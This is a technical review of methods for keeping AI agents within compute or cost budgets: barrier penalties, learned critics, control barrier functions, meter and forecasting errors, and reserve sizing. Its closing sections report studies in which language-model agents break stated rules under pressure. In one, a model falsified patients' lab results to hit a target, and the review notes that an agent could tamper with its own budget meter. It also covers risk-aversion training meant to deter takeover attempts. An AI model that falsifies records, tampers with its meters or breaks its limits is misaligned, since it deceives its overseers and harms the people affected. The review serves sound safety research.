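An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose value the critic has overestimated, even if the critic's errors average zero. Suppose the GPU agent can stop, for a known score of 0, or start one of ten jobs. Each job would take it close to the limit and has a true score of −10 once the barrier's penalty is included. If the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, at least one job looks better than stopping 82% of the time. The highest job estimate averages about 5. If only one job were available, the agent would wrongly start it 16% of the time.

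The barrier also makes these errors largest near the limit. If the critic overestimates the final margin by half an hour, it understates the log barrier's penalty by about 0.5 units when the true margin is 10 hours, and by 6.9 units when the true margin is half an hour. Value estimates therefore vary most for jobs that finish near the limit, so one of those jobs is more likely to rank highest by chance.

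The error then spreads to the previous state, because that state's target includes the estimate for the action that looked best. Lee, Yang and Park (2026), in *Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem*, describe a feedback loop in which a critic trained on an inflated target inflates the next one. This is their conjecture for why their method did better. Their evidence is learning curves of total reward, which don't show how large the errors were or whether they clustered near a boundary.

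Training corrects some of these errors, since an agent that tries an overvalued job sees the actual result. That doesn't help much with a job that hangs once in a thousand runs, or with an agent that has stopped learning.

### Rewards normalised within a group

Language-model training often has no critic. GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above their group's average, instead gives each one an advantage,

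advantage = (reward − group average)/group standard deviation.

Answers with a negative advantage become less likely. Suppose four runs include two successes worth 1, a failure within budget worth 0, and an overrun:

| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, −1 | 0.90, −0.30, 0.90, −1.51 |
| 1, 0, 1, −1,000 | 0.578, 0.576, 0.578, −1.732 |

Success and failure are 1.2 standard deviations apart with the mild penalty but only about 0.002 apart with the severe one, so under the severe penalty training reinforces the failed run almost as strongly as the successful ones. The severe penalty also does little more than the mild one to discourage overruns. No advantage in a group of four can be below −√3, or about −1.73, so raising the penalty from 1,000 to a million barely changes the advantages. Normalisation therefore removes the unbounded growth that distinguishes a barrier from other penalties.

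Changing the division doesn't solve the problem. Without it, success and failure are 1 unit apart again, but the group average is still −249.5, so the failed run has an advantage of 249.5. Dividing by the spread of the whole batch, as the NVIDIA team did, extends the problem to every group, because one reward of −1,000 among 1,000 runs reduces the gap between success and failure to about 0.03 in all of them.

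Normalisation also removes the absolute scale of rewards. Multiplying every reward in a group by 1,000 leaves the advantages unchanged, so the agent doesn't learn from training that one task matters more than another. However, normalisation preserves the order of the runs within each group. If success earns 1,000 and an overrun carries a penalty of 10, a successful overrun scores 990 and ranks above a failure within budget. Training then reinforces the overrun just as it would if success earned 1 and overruns carried no penalty.

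Even small penalties can reverse the training signal for a correct answer. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three wrong answers and three correct ones, which are 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens long. Without a length penalty, each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong answer gets 0. With the penalty, the correct answers' rewards fall to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, while the wrong answers stay at 0. The longest correct answer now scores below the group average of 0.255, so its advantage falls from 1 to −0.17 and training discourages it.

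One method compares correct answers only with each other. It gives shorter ones more weight but keeps a positive signal for every correct answer, and a separate term discourages wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics questions, it shortened the answers of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by 77%, with a 1.1% loss in performance. The next-best method shortened them by 68%, with a 4.3% loss.

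This rule would be wrong for a hard budget, because a GPU run that succeeds by using 150 hours would still get a positive signal.

### Keeping the barrier out of the targets

A critic can predict consumption instead of the penalty, and the designer can then apply the barrier to the prediction. For the GPU agent, consumption always lies between 0 and 150 hours. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* does this with an algorithm called CSAC-LB. A separate critic estimates the safety cost, and the log barrier enters the objective of the actor, the network that chooses actions. A straight line replaces the steepest part of the barrier, so the penalty remains defined and still has a slope after a violation.

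As with the relaxed barriers described earlier, the line's slope is finite, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. If the critic predicts average consumption, the barrier doesn't limit individual runs, which is also a weakness of IPO.

In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) instead train a critic to predict the worst violation still to come. At each step, its target is the larger of the current violation and the estimate for the next state. They explain that this also works for a remaining budget. For the GPU agent, an estimate of −20 would mean that the run will end with 20 hours left, and an estimate of +8 would mean that it will go 8 hours over. These targets stay within a known range however valuable the task is.

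The method then requires the prediction to be zero or less and enforces this with a penalty weight for each state. The weight would grow without limit in states from which a violation is unavoidable, so the method caps it. The method also assumes that each action has one predictable outcome.

### The log-barrier critic and the Huber potential

The method that Lee and colleagues propose puts a log barrier inside the critic's training, but not on a resource limit. It relies on a known property of the true values, which are the lowest numbers that satisfy

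value of an action ≥ reward + γ × average value of any next action

everywhere. Their critic pushes its estimates down, while a log barrier of strength η keeps each estimate above the right-hand side. As η shrinks, the solution approaches the true values from above.

A network can't keep every inequality satisfied, because an update for one state changes its estimates for others. Where an inequality fails, a straight line of slope 1,000, or 100 in some experiments, therefore replaces the barrier. The two pieces don't meet at the boundary, where the penalty, before multiplying by η, drops from about 13.8 just inside to 0 just outside. This jump does little harm in training, which follows the slope, because the slope pushes estimates inward on both sides of the boundary. But an agent whose budget penalty used the same formula could reduce that penalty by stepping just over the limit. Feller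 and Ebenbauer's relaxed barriers avoid the jump by using a replacement curve that matches the logarithm where the two join.

The new critic learned much better than a standard one on CartPole, a task in which a cart must keep a pole upright, and about as well on most of the other simple tasks. It also did better on four of five simulated robots with more complex movement. Lee and colleagues suggest that the new critic better handles CartPole's sharp boundary between surviving and failing. They also found it very sensitive to η and used values from 0.25 to 7 for the simple tasks.

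The method has a more serious weakness when overruns are rare. In practice, the algorithm applies the inequality to individual samples instead of averages, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces a bias when outcomes are random. For the job worth 90 units in 999 runs and −10,000 in the other, minimising their loss with η = 1 gives an estimate of 91, when the true average is 79.9. The estimate has to stay above the good outcomes and the overrun barely affects it, which is also why this critic would avoid the large swings of squared error.

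Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, bound the penalty deliberately, and contrast their approach with the infinite penalty in Sauté RL. They track the accumulated excess z, which is negative when the agent has spent less than its allowance. The penalty Φ(z) is

- zero when z is zero or less;
- Λz²/(2W) when z is between 0 and W;
- Λ(z − W/2) above W.

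This is a Huber potential, a curve that starts as a quadratic and continues as a straight line. The penalty at each step is the change in Φ, so the penalties over a run add up to the final Φ, and a step that reduces the excess has a negative penalty. The Huber potential is used instead of a quadratic or exponential penalty because, with those, a single step could change the score by a huge amount once z was large. With the Huber potential, the penalty for one more unit never exceeds Λ.

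Although the agent has to learn how its environment works, its total excess over T steps provably grows only about as fast as √T, so the average excess per step approaches zero. The proof covers problems small enough to store in a table, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a limit on average use. The penalty would work poorly for a single GPU run. With Λ = 10 and W = 10 hours, an agent at s = 5 would stop 5 hours over budget, and at any s above 10 it would take all 150 hours.

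### Using a value function as a barrier

A critic can also supply the function h for a control barrier function. Massiani and colleagues, who proved that a large enough finite penalty keeps an optimal agent safe, give conditions under which the resulting value function is a CBF in continuous time:

- Every state from which failure is avoidable has a higher value than every state from which it isn't.
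- The avoidable states form a closed and bounded set, and the value changes smoothly within it.
- The value has a non-zero slope at the edge of that set.

Subtracting a threshold that lies between the two groups of values then gives a valid h.

A budget can break these conditions. The value isn't smooth if an agent with 99 hours gets nothing from a job that needs 100. If the value includes task reward, a higher s can make an overrun look better than stopping. This violates the requirement that safe states have higher values, and what the filter permits would then depend on the stakes.

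*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by training a separate critic on safety alone. The reward is 1 for every safe step, and a violation ends the episode with a reward of 0. With γ = 0.99, a state from which the agent can stay safe forever has a value of exactly 100, while a state from which it must fail within 10 steps has a value of at most 9.6. Any threshold between those values separates the two kinds of state, and the calculation does not involve s.

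Such a critic could learn which GPU jobs can't be canceled. If one of them will exceed the budget in 4 steps, the state after launch is worth about 3.9 instead of 100. But a state in which the agent can still stop is worth 100 whether 90 hours remain or 1, so the critic gives the agent no reason to keep a reserve. To keep 5 hours in reserve, the designer has to define having fewer than 5 hours left as a violation.

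Tan and colleagues tested critics on CartPole with two measures. Validity is the share of sampled states in which the CBF conditions hold, and coverage is the share that h classifies as safe. Both are necessary, because a function that calls every state unsafe is perfectly valid and useless. They also used each critic as a filter on random actions, replacing any action whose estimate fell below the threshold with the highest-rated one. Three of their versions gave these averages:

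| Critic | Steps balanced when choosing every action | Prediction error | Validity | Coverage | Steps balanced when filtering random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 493 | 2.43 | 48% | 77% | 9 |
| Output limited to the possible range | 500 | 2.09 | 75% | 48% | 21 |
| Ordinary network with extra training on unsafe states | 465 | 0.96 | 60% | 60% | 21 |

The ordinary critic came close to the task's maximum of 500 steps, but when used as a filter it kept the pole up for only 9 steps. The critic with the lowest prediction error had lower validity than the one with limited outputs, so low error didn't guarantee a good barrier. These results show that a critic can succeed at the task and still badly misjudge a boundary, but they don't separate selection error from other mistakes.

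Combining limited outputs with the extra training brought validity close to 100%, but the filter still allowed some failures, which Tan and colleagues attribute to checking only a sample of states. The extra training would be easy to apply to a budget, because a designer can invent records with a negative balance and label them unsafe without using any GPU-hours. In their tests on simulated walking robots, data from random behaviour generally produced better filters than data from expert behaviour. Likewise, records from careful agents that always stop early would contain little information about states near the budget's limit.

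### What a small error does to the guarantee

Tan and colleagues prove that an imperfect critic can still supply a valid CBF if its error is below half the gap between safe and doomed states. In the example with 10 steps and γ = 0.99, the gap is about 90, so an error of up to 45 is acceptable. (The paper prints 47, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

Larger errors weaken the rule that limits how fast h may fall. With an error of ε, the rule must allow h to fall by a fraction of at least 2ε/gap in one step. To limit the fall to 10% per step, the error must be below about 4.5. At an error of 45, the rule allows h to fall to zero in one step.

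The permitted error also shrinks if failure can take a long time to arrive. It falls from 45 to 18 when the agent can spend 100 steps in a doomed state before failing, and to 0.33 at 500 steps, on a scale where a safe state has a value of 100. A long job that the agent can't cancel could easily create such a delay.

This is a bound on the largest error in any state, whereas training reduces the average squared error. A critic can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in a few states near the resource limit. An agent that searches for valuable actions that pass the filter is likely to find those states.

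He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, calculate how much room to leave for errors. Their learned function scores an action directly, so the filter doesn't need to predict the next state, and a score of zero or less permits the action. If the function is off by at most ε and β is the share of h that must remain after each step, one version of their method requires two changes:

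- tighten the limit by 2βε/(1 − β);
- accept actions with scores up to (1 + β)ε/(1 − β) instead of zero.

Under a 10% rule, β is 0.9, so these come to 18ε and 19ε. An error ε equivalent to half a GPU-hour would then require a reserve of 9 GPU-hours, compared with 1 GPU-hour if β were 0.5.

The filter has to accept higher scores because an error could otherwise make it reject every action. The proof also assumes that the system can always reduce a violation, as a car can by braking, but an agent can't recover GPU-hours it has used. If stopping uses none of the budget, however, the designer can leave the threshold at zero and make the agent stop whenever the filter rejects every action. With an error of half an hour and β = 0.9, any action the filter accepts takes the agent at most 0.45 hours past the boundary, and stopping takes it no further, so a reserve of half an hour is enough.

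All of this depends on knowing the bound ε for every state and action. He and colleagues can use such a bound when they derive the function from a known CBF or from an expert controller that is already safe. They give no formal guarantee for the version learned by reinforcement learning, which most resembles an ordinary critic, because its error could be arbitrarily large. A budget designer can often avoid the problem because the meter already supplies h, the number of hours left. Learning is then needed only for what the meter can't measure, such as how long the agent's current jobs will take to shut down.

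## Errors in metering, forecasting and timing

An agent that reads its remaining hours from a meter doesn't have to learn them, but the reading can still be wrong. Under the log barrier, the agent stops when the meter shows μ/s hours left. If the meter overstates the remaining budget by ε hours, the true margin is

μ/s − ε,

which is negative once s exceeds μ/ε. With μ = 10 and an error of half an hour, the agent goes over budget at any stakes above 20.

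The barrier's penalty is still infinite at the limit, so no task value outweighs it. But when the stakes are high, the agent goes so close to the limit that a small error is enough to take it across. At s = 100, the agent is 24 minutes over the limit when the meter shows 6 minutes left. The overrun stays below ε because the agent still stops before the meter reads zero.

Other penalty shapes tolerate the same half-hour error at higher stakes. The inverse barrier with μ = 100 fails above s = μ/ε², or 400. The exponential penalty, which is finite and leaves 10 − 2 ln s hours, fails above about s = 116, nearly six times the stakes at which the log barrier fails.

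The rule of a control barrier function (CBF) doesn't include the stakes, but a CBF without a reserve has a similar weakness. Under the 10% rule, an agent that always uses its full allowance has less than half an hour left on the meter after 51 steps, and high stakes give it a reason to take all of them. If the meter overstates the remaining time by half an hour at that point, the agent has already exceeded its budget.

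### Late and incomplete readings

If the cluster updates its meter every 15 minutes, an agent running 40 GPUs can use 10 GPU-hours between updates, which is its whole margin at s = 1. The critical value μ/ε is therefore 1, and the agent can go over budget at any stakes above that. If each update also takes 5 minutes to arrive, unseen use can reach 13.3 GPU-hours.

Most of this error is avoidable, because the agent's software has a record of how many GPUs it has started. It can subtract their use since the last reading and correct the estimate when the next reading arrives. The remaining error comes from use that the software has no record of, such as by a job that restarted itself.

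The designer can also reduce the number of GPUs as the budget runs down, so that the agent uses less between meter readings. If the agent may use at most a tenth of its remaining hours between readings, it can run 40 GPUs with 100 hours left, 20 with 50 hours left and 4 with 10 hours left.

When several agents share a budget, a delay of even a few seconds between checking it and recording a cost can lead to overspending. Khan ran three sub-agents at once, each of which checked the shared budget before calling a language model and recorded the cost afterwards. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, and together they overspent by 15% in all 30 trials. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how this overspending can happen but not how often it does. When each sub-agent reserved its estimated cost before the call, and a lock let only one do so at a time, no trial went over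 budget.

If a meter misses a constant share of consumption, its error grows throughout the run. Khan used 1,000 real pairs of reserved and actual costs to simulate a provider that reports only part of the cost it bills. Each row below covers 1,000 simulated sessions.

| Real cost divided by reported cost | Sessions over budget | Average overspend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 666 | 14% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 138% |
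| 10 | 1,000 | 354% |

Khan chose these ratios, so they don't measure how inaccurate real providers are. But Khan cites four bug reports about missing or wrong usage data in one agent framework, and notes that a streamed response may never deliver its final usage figure if the user cancels it.

A reserve is a restrictive remedy for this kind of error. If the meter counts only half of the GPU agent's consumption, the agent has to stop when the reading reaches 50 hours. Checking the count against the provider's actual bill is less restrictive. In the simulation with a ratio of 5, correcting the count after every three calls cut the average overspend from 138% to 23%, although 593 of the 1,000 sessions still overspent.

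### Forecasting the next call

An accurate meter shows what the agent has used, but the agent also has to estimate what its next action will cost. For a call to a language model, the price per token can change during a run. Cached text can cost a tenth of the normal input price, so if the cache has expired, a forecast that includes this discount will be a tenth of the actual cost of that text. Providers also charge for the hidden tokens that reasoning models generate, which Khan puts at 5 to 50 times the visible output.

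Khan's software reserves a cautious estimate before each call, refuses the call if the reservation doesn't fit, and returns the unused part afterwards. Khan compared three ways of making the estimate:

| Basis of the estimate | Amount reserved relative to real cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the request, with a fixed safety factor | 6.2 times on average, 2.5 times at the median | Negligible |
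| Length of the request, with an adaptive factor | 2.1 times at the median | Negligible |
| Direct token count | 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

The fixed safety factor for Anthropic's models is 2 because the worst undercount in Khan's tests, on a request with nested tool descriptions, was by a factor of 1.88.

Since the software returns unused reservations, a cautious estimate wastes budget only near the end of a run. If the software reserves f times a task's real cost c, the agent has to stop once less than f × c remains. In one of Khan's test deployments, which had a cap of $0.05, the agent completed 22 tasks for $0.0404 and the software refused the other 18, leaving 19% of the budget unspent. A task cost about $0.0018, but the software reserved 5.64 times that amount, so the next task needed a reservation of about $0.0104 when only $0.0096 remained.

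With the same estimator, a GPU agent running one-hour jobs would stop with up to 5.6 hours left. Direct counting would reduce this to about an hour. Over 1,000 language-model calls, the delay would total 16 to 29 minutes, which is worth accepting when each unit of budget is valuable.

Khan's guarantee doesn't cover these hidden tokens, and in tests of extended reasoning, reservations were 12 to 40 times the real cost. A provider's own limit on reasoning restores a usable bound, as a timeout does for a GPU job. At $15 per million tokens, for example, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens keeps that part of the cost to about 1.5 cents per call.

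### What can happen between checks

As noted earlier, an agent can overspend between checks even if it follows the continuous CBF rule at each one. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, calculate corrections that prevent this. One of them, with h as the remaining budget, is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + L·T·Δ.

Here T is the time between checks, Δ is the fastest the system can change, and L limits how much the rule's terms can change as the system moves. For a GPU agent with α(h) = 0.1h per hour, L is 0.1 and Δ is 40 with all its GPUs running. With 15-minute checks, the added term is 1, so the agent may spend at a rate of 0.1h − 1 and has to stop with 10 hours left. With checks every minute, it could continue until 40 minutes were left.

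Breeden and colleagues also derive a less wasteful condition by starting from the discrete rule:

dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη,

where γ is the share of h that the system may use before the next check and η is the most its spending rate can accelerate. If the number of GPUs stays fixed between checks, η is zero and the agent needs no extra reserve. The filter simply has to count everything the agent will use before the next check. If the cluster can add GPUs on its own, at up to 16 per hour, the correction is ½ × 0.25 × 16 = 2, so the agent may start with two fewer GPUs.

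In simulations of a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning, the new conditions made it possible to complete tasks that the existing method could not. A robot can be safe at two successive checks and still hit something in between, so *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a buffer to the discrete rule. A budget doesn't need that buffer. The agent can't recover used hours, so if some remain at the next check, some remained throughout.

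### Preparing for the worst case

If a designer can prove that the total error never exceeds ε hours, placing the barrier's wall ε hours before the real limit prevents overruns, however harmful they would be. With the wall at 99.5 hours and an error of up to half an hour, the true margin is always at least μ/s. The extra half hour of reserve reduces task value by s/2 units.

A robust CBF includes the error bound in the rule for each step. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Proxy Control Barrier Functions*, use one for a controller that follows a planned path with an error of at most ρ. In simplified form, it requires

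predicted dh/dt − (largest effect of one unit of error) × ρ ≥ −α(h).

Suppose the GPU agent's job may use up to w hours more than its forecast u. The robust 10% rule is then u + w ≤ 0.1h. With w = 0.5, the agent may plan to use 9.5 hours when 100 remain, but none once 5 remain. A possible error of half an hour therefore leaves 5 hours unused, compared with only half an hour if the rule lets the agent use all of h in one step. Wang and Xu note that methods designed for the worst disturbance tend to be too conservative.

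Input-to-state safety takes the opposite approach, keeping the original limit and calculating how far errors can push the system past it. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, developed their version because engineers already left buffers for errors but had no way to calculate the size needed. Their condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − ι(d),

where d is the size of the largest disturbance and ι is a function that rises from zero as d does. If α(h) = λh, the system stays in the larger region

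h + ι(d)/λ ≥ 0.

In one example, a controller keeps a quantity x at or below 2 when nothing disturbs it, but a constant disturbance of 1 can make x grow without limit. A corrected controller keeps x at or below 2.25. This guarantee becomes less useful as disturbances grow, because the guaranteed bound then rises far above the original limit.

For a budget with λ = 0.1 per step and an error of up to half an hour per step, the larger region extends 5 hours past the limit. This suggests a 5-hour reserve, the same as the robust rule, but the proof assumes that the controller can push h back up. For a GPU agent, as with the learned CBF earlier, half an hour of reserve is enough if stopping ends all consumption. If a background process keeps using half an hour per step after the agent stops, any reserve eventually runs out.

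### Accepting a small chance of an overrun

When errors are usually small but occasionally large, preparing for the worst case can waste most of the budget. A probabilistic CBF instead requires each step to satisfy the rule with a chosen probability. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, write this as

P[h(k+1) ≥ a·h(k)] ≥ 1 − δ,

where a is the share of h that must remain and δ is the permitted risk. They prove that the system then stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. To keep the total risk of a 100-step run at 0.1%, δ has to be about 0.001%.

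To check the condition, a designer needs only the average and standard deviation σ of what will remain after the step. It holds if

average of [h(k+1) − a·h(k)] ≥ σ√((1 − δ)/δ).

With a = 0, the right-hand side is the reserve the agent should expect to have after the step. The table shows its size when σ is half an hour, compared with the reserve needed if the errors are normally distributed.

| Risk per step | Reserve for any distribution | Reserve for a normal distribution |
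|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 0.1% | 15.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 0.001% | 158 hours | 2.1 hours |

In the last row, an agent that knows only the average and standard deviation could never start work, because the reserve exceeds its whole budget. Assuming a normal distribution avoids this but may badly underestimate rare overruns. The running risk allowance described earlier lets the agent save most of the 0.1% for its last few jobs, since early steps are far from the limit.

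An agent can use forecast errors from past runs to set its reserve. If it has records of 999 similar jobs and the next job comes from the same distribution, the chance that the next error exceeds all the earlier ones is at most 1 in 1,000. The largest earlier error is so a reasonable reserve for one job at a 0.1% risk. Mestres and colleagues also derive conditions from recorded samples. These conditions hold with high confidence rather than certainty, because the sample may be unrepresentative. They tested their methods on a four-legged robot, both in simulation and in hardware.

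The risk for a whole run depends heavily on what the designer knows about the errors. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, start from a rule that holds only on average:

E[h(k+1)] ≥ a·h(k).

If h starts at its maximum, their bound on the chance of crossing the limit within K steps simplifies to 1 − a^K. For an agent that uses a tenth of its remaining GPU hours per step, the bound is 88% after 20 steps. This is too loose to be useful, because a rule that limits only the average still allows a rare but enormous overrun.

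Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, obtain a much tighter bound by also limiting the variance and the largest unexpected loss, D. The chance of crossing is then at most

[v/(ℓ + v)]^(ℓ + v) × e^ℓ,

where ℓ = a^K·h(0)/D and v = Kσ²/D². If no step uses more than 2 hours above its expected amount and σ is half an hour, the bound after 20 steps is about 0.1%. A worst-case analysis can't guarantee that this run stays within budget, because an extra 2 hours at every step would exhaust it before step 20.

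### Sizing the reserve

The earlier reserve of 5 GPU-hours allowed 3 for a meter that reads 3% low and 2 for saving results. Adding 10 GPU-hours for use between readings would bring it to 15. Adding another 10 for 15-minute checks would count the same GPU-hours twice.

Reducing the errors may be worth more than enlarging the reserve. If tracking the running GPUs cuts the unseen use from 10 hours to half an hour, the agent can use 9.5 more hours. At s = 25, those hours are worth about 238 units per run.

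Adding the largest possible errors gives a cautious reserve, since they may not all occur together. If the errors are independent, their standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 3 and 4 hours give 5 hours rather than 7. But errors often have a common cause. A network fault, for example, could delay the meter and make jobs hang at the same time, and the agent would then need the whole reserve.

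### Errors that no margin covers

No finite reserve can guarantee safety if an error has no upper limit. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues point out that a system with unbounded random disturbances will leave any bounded safe region if it runs forever. An overrun can still be unlikely in a run of fixed length, but ruling it out requires an enforceable bound, such as a timeout.

A margin also doesn't protect resources that the meter leaves out. Under the log barrier with μ = 10, another GPU-hour adds about 1 unit to the penalty with 10 hours left, and at least 20 with half an hour left. If the agent can send the same work to an unmetered outside service, the penalty doesn't rise. The incentive to switch therefore grows as the GPU budget runs low. The designer needs to include the outside service in the budget or give it a separate limit.

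A margin is also unreliable if the agent can influence the meter, because the reading may then stay low however much the agent uses.

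## Testing the margin and adding a hard cap

A designer can find many of these problems before deployment by comparing the margin the agent leaves with the margin the design predicts. For the GPU agent, this means varying the value of an hour, the number of hours the agent has, and how far each job's actual use differs from its forecast.

### A test for the margin

Suppose the designer trained the agent at stakes from 0.1 to 10. The test should cover s = 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, because an agent that behaves well at familiar stakes may still override its penalty at higher ones. Some runs should also offer a large one-off prize, either with one hour left or one hour past the limit. Testing budgets of 50, 100 and 200 hours shows whether the agent responds to its remaining budget. The designer can also compare exact forecasts of job times, random errors of about half an hour per job, and an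 occasional job that hangs. That makes 45 combinations, not counting the prize runs.

For each combination, the designer should record every run's final margin, as well as how often the agent overspends and by how much. The average margin is not enough, because an agent that usually leaves 11 hours but overspends by 9 hours in one run in 20 still leaves 10 hours on average.

The next step is to compare the margins with the theory. Each tenfold rise in the stakes should cut the margin to a tenth under a log barrier and to about a third under an inverse barrier. Under the exponential penalty it should take off 4.6 hours, and with a reserve that a filter enforces, the margin should never fall below the reserve. Departures from these patterns suggest what went wrong:

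| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The margin shrinks faster than predicted | The agent underestimates the penalty near the limit, or values the task more than the designer assumed |
| The margin stays at 10 hours under a log barrier, whatever the stakes | The agent has learned a habit of stopping there and isn't weighing the penalty against the task |
| The agent stops at 90 hours with a budget of 50, 100 or 200 | The agent ignores its remaining budget |
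| Most margins match the prediction but a few runs go over | Costs or meter readings vary more than the design allows for |

A constant margin under a log barrier may look like good news, but the objective doesn't support it, so further training could remove it.

A test with no overruns also proves less than it seems to. If none of n independent runs goes over budget, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

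1 − 0.025^(1/n).

The upper limit on the overrun rate is 3.6% after 100 runs with no overruns, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,700 such runs. The runs also have to differ from each other. Khan points out that repeated runs are nearly identical when the language model's sampling randomness is turned off, so 30 repeats provide much less evidence than 30 varied runs. Khan therefore ran 160 more trials at four levels of randomness and found no overruns, which puts the upper limit at 2.3%.

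At up to 100 GPU-hours each, 3,700 runs could use 370,000 GPU-hours. A simulator that returns the compute use and results of past jobs needs far less, so real jobs can be kept for a small final check. That check can catch errors that nobody thought to include in the simulator. The designer should also repeat some simulated runs with the filter switched off, to find out how much of the margin comes from the agent.

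### Does caution learned at low stakes carry over?

Designers can simulate a valuable task, but they can rarely train an agent on tasks where a mistake would be truly expensive. They have to rely on caution learned on cheap tasks. The most relevant experiments come from a proposal to make AI agents averse to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training agents so that each extra dollar, or its equivalent in computing power, matters less to them than the last. One utility function with this property is

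u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars. An agent with this utility prefers a certain $40 to a coin flip for $100. Its utility can never exceed 1, and $1,000 already provides 99.995% of that, so far larger prizes add almost nothing. Forethought calculates that the agent would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of unlimited wealth. The hope is that a misaligned agent would then accept a small payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a takeover.

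*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) built on an earlier experiment from the same year that tested whether this preference survives a large rise in stakes. In that experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then offered it "astronomical" gambles, with prizes such as 10^70 dollars, and told it to treat these as correspondingly vast amounts of resources. In each case the model could choose a likely modest gain or a less likely but far larger one.

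Before training, the model chose the safer option about 2% of the time. Training on worked examples of risk-averse answers raised this to 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activations to 39%. The researchers called the results encouraging but insufficient, since even the best versions took the risky option about a third of the time.

Dhoot and colleagues tried a different method on four newer models, two Qwen and two Google Gemma. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to behave as if that description were always in its prompt. The training used open-ended situations, whereas the earlier methods used menus of gambles with stated probabilities. They then changed the test format, for example by having the model act through a tool call or divide up a budget freely.

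The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the risk-averse action 90% and 95% of the time in the changed formats, compared with 46% to 57% for the menu-trained versions. On the Gemma models, the menu-trained versions did as well or better. When models could allocate a budget freely, the menu-trained ones often put all of it into the gamble. After character training, the larger Gemma model instead turned down every favourable gamble in a test of over-caution.

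This is weak but useful evidence about a learned budget penalty. Caution learned with small prizes can partly carry over to enormous ones, and on the Gemma models it also transferred strongly from money to GPU-hours. But a failure rate of one in three is far too high for a budget, and the models were answering questions about imaginary wealth, not monitoring resource use over a long task.

The trained preference also differs from a barrier at high stakes. Under the bounded utility, the safe choice is correct even at astronomical stakes. Poor generalisation might make an agent overspend, but under the log barrier with μ = 10, even an agent that had learned the penalty perfectly would leave a margin of only 36 seconds at s = 1,000.

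Applying the bounded utility to the task value instead would preserve the agent's margin by making it abandon the most valuable work. After one hour at s = 1,000, the agent would already have 99.995% of the maximum, so even a tiny penalty would make it stop. Forethought's proposal avoids this because it concerns the agent's own wealth, so the agent can still care about its user's task in the ordinary way.

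The free-allocation result suggests that tests should vary the form of the decision as well as the stakes. An agent that passes when asked "stop or continue?" should also be tested with a blank job schedule and a tool that lets it reserve machines.

### Limits that exist only in text

Many agents were not trained with a budget penalty and have only a limit in their instructions. In several recent experiments, language models readily broke such limits when the limits conflicted with a goal.

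*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. Each scenario has a "mandated" version, which orders the agent to reach the target, and an "incentivized" version, which only describes the target as desirable. Across 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most models had rates of at least 25%. Mandating the target made violations more common in eight models but less common in three, so models also committed violations without being ordered to reach the target.

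In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in its database qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 decided that the other 25 had "data entry errors" and overwrote their laboratory results. An agent that can edit its own budget meter could overwrite the readings in the same way.

Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 80 runs, but the runs came from 40 scenarios. Treating each scenario as one observation, Li and colleagues put the upper limit on its failure rate at 8.8%. They say the benchmark can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often deployed agents break rules.

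In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents tasks that were difficult or impossible to complete within the rules, such as reaching Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying. They measured the share of rules each agent followed and how often it succeeded. Reaching the goal counted as a success even if the agent broke a rule, and so did a justified refusal if the task was impossible.

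| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-4o followed fewer rules and reached more goals, as an agent trading one for the other would. Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse at both, so a trade-off can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the rules more prominently in GPT-4o's instructions didn't help, and neither did asking it to check its own plan. Hiding the urgency and the tool failures from the decision-making part of the system raised Gemini's adherence to the rules under pressure to 55.8%, but barely helped GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and Jiang and Tang acknowledge that the stakes existed only in text.

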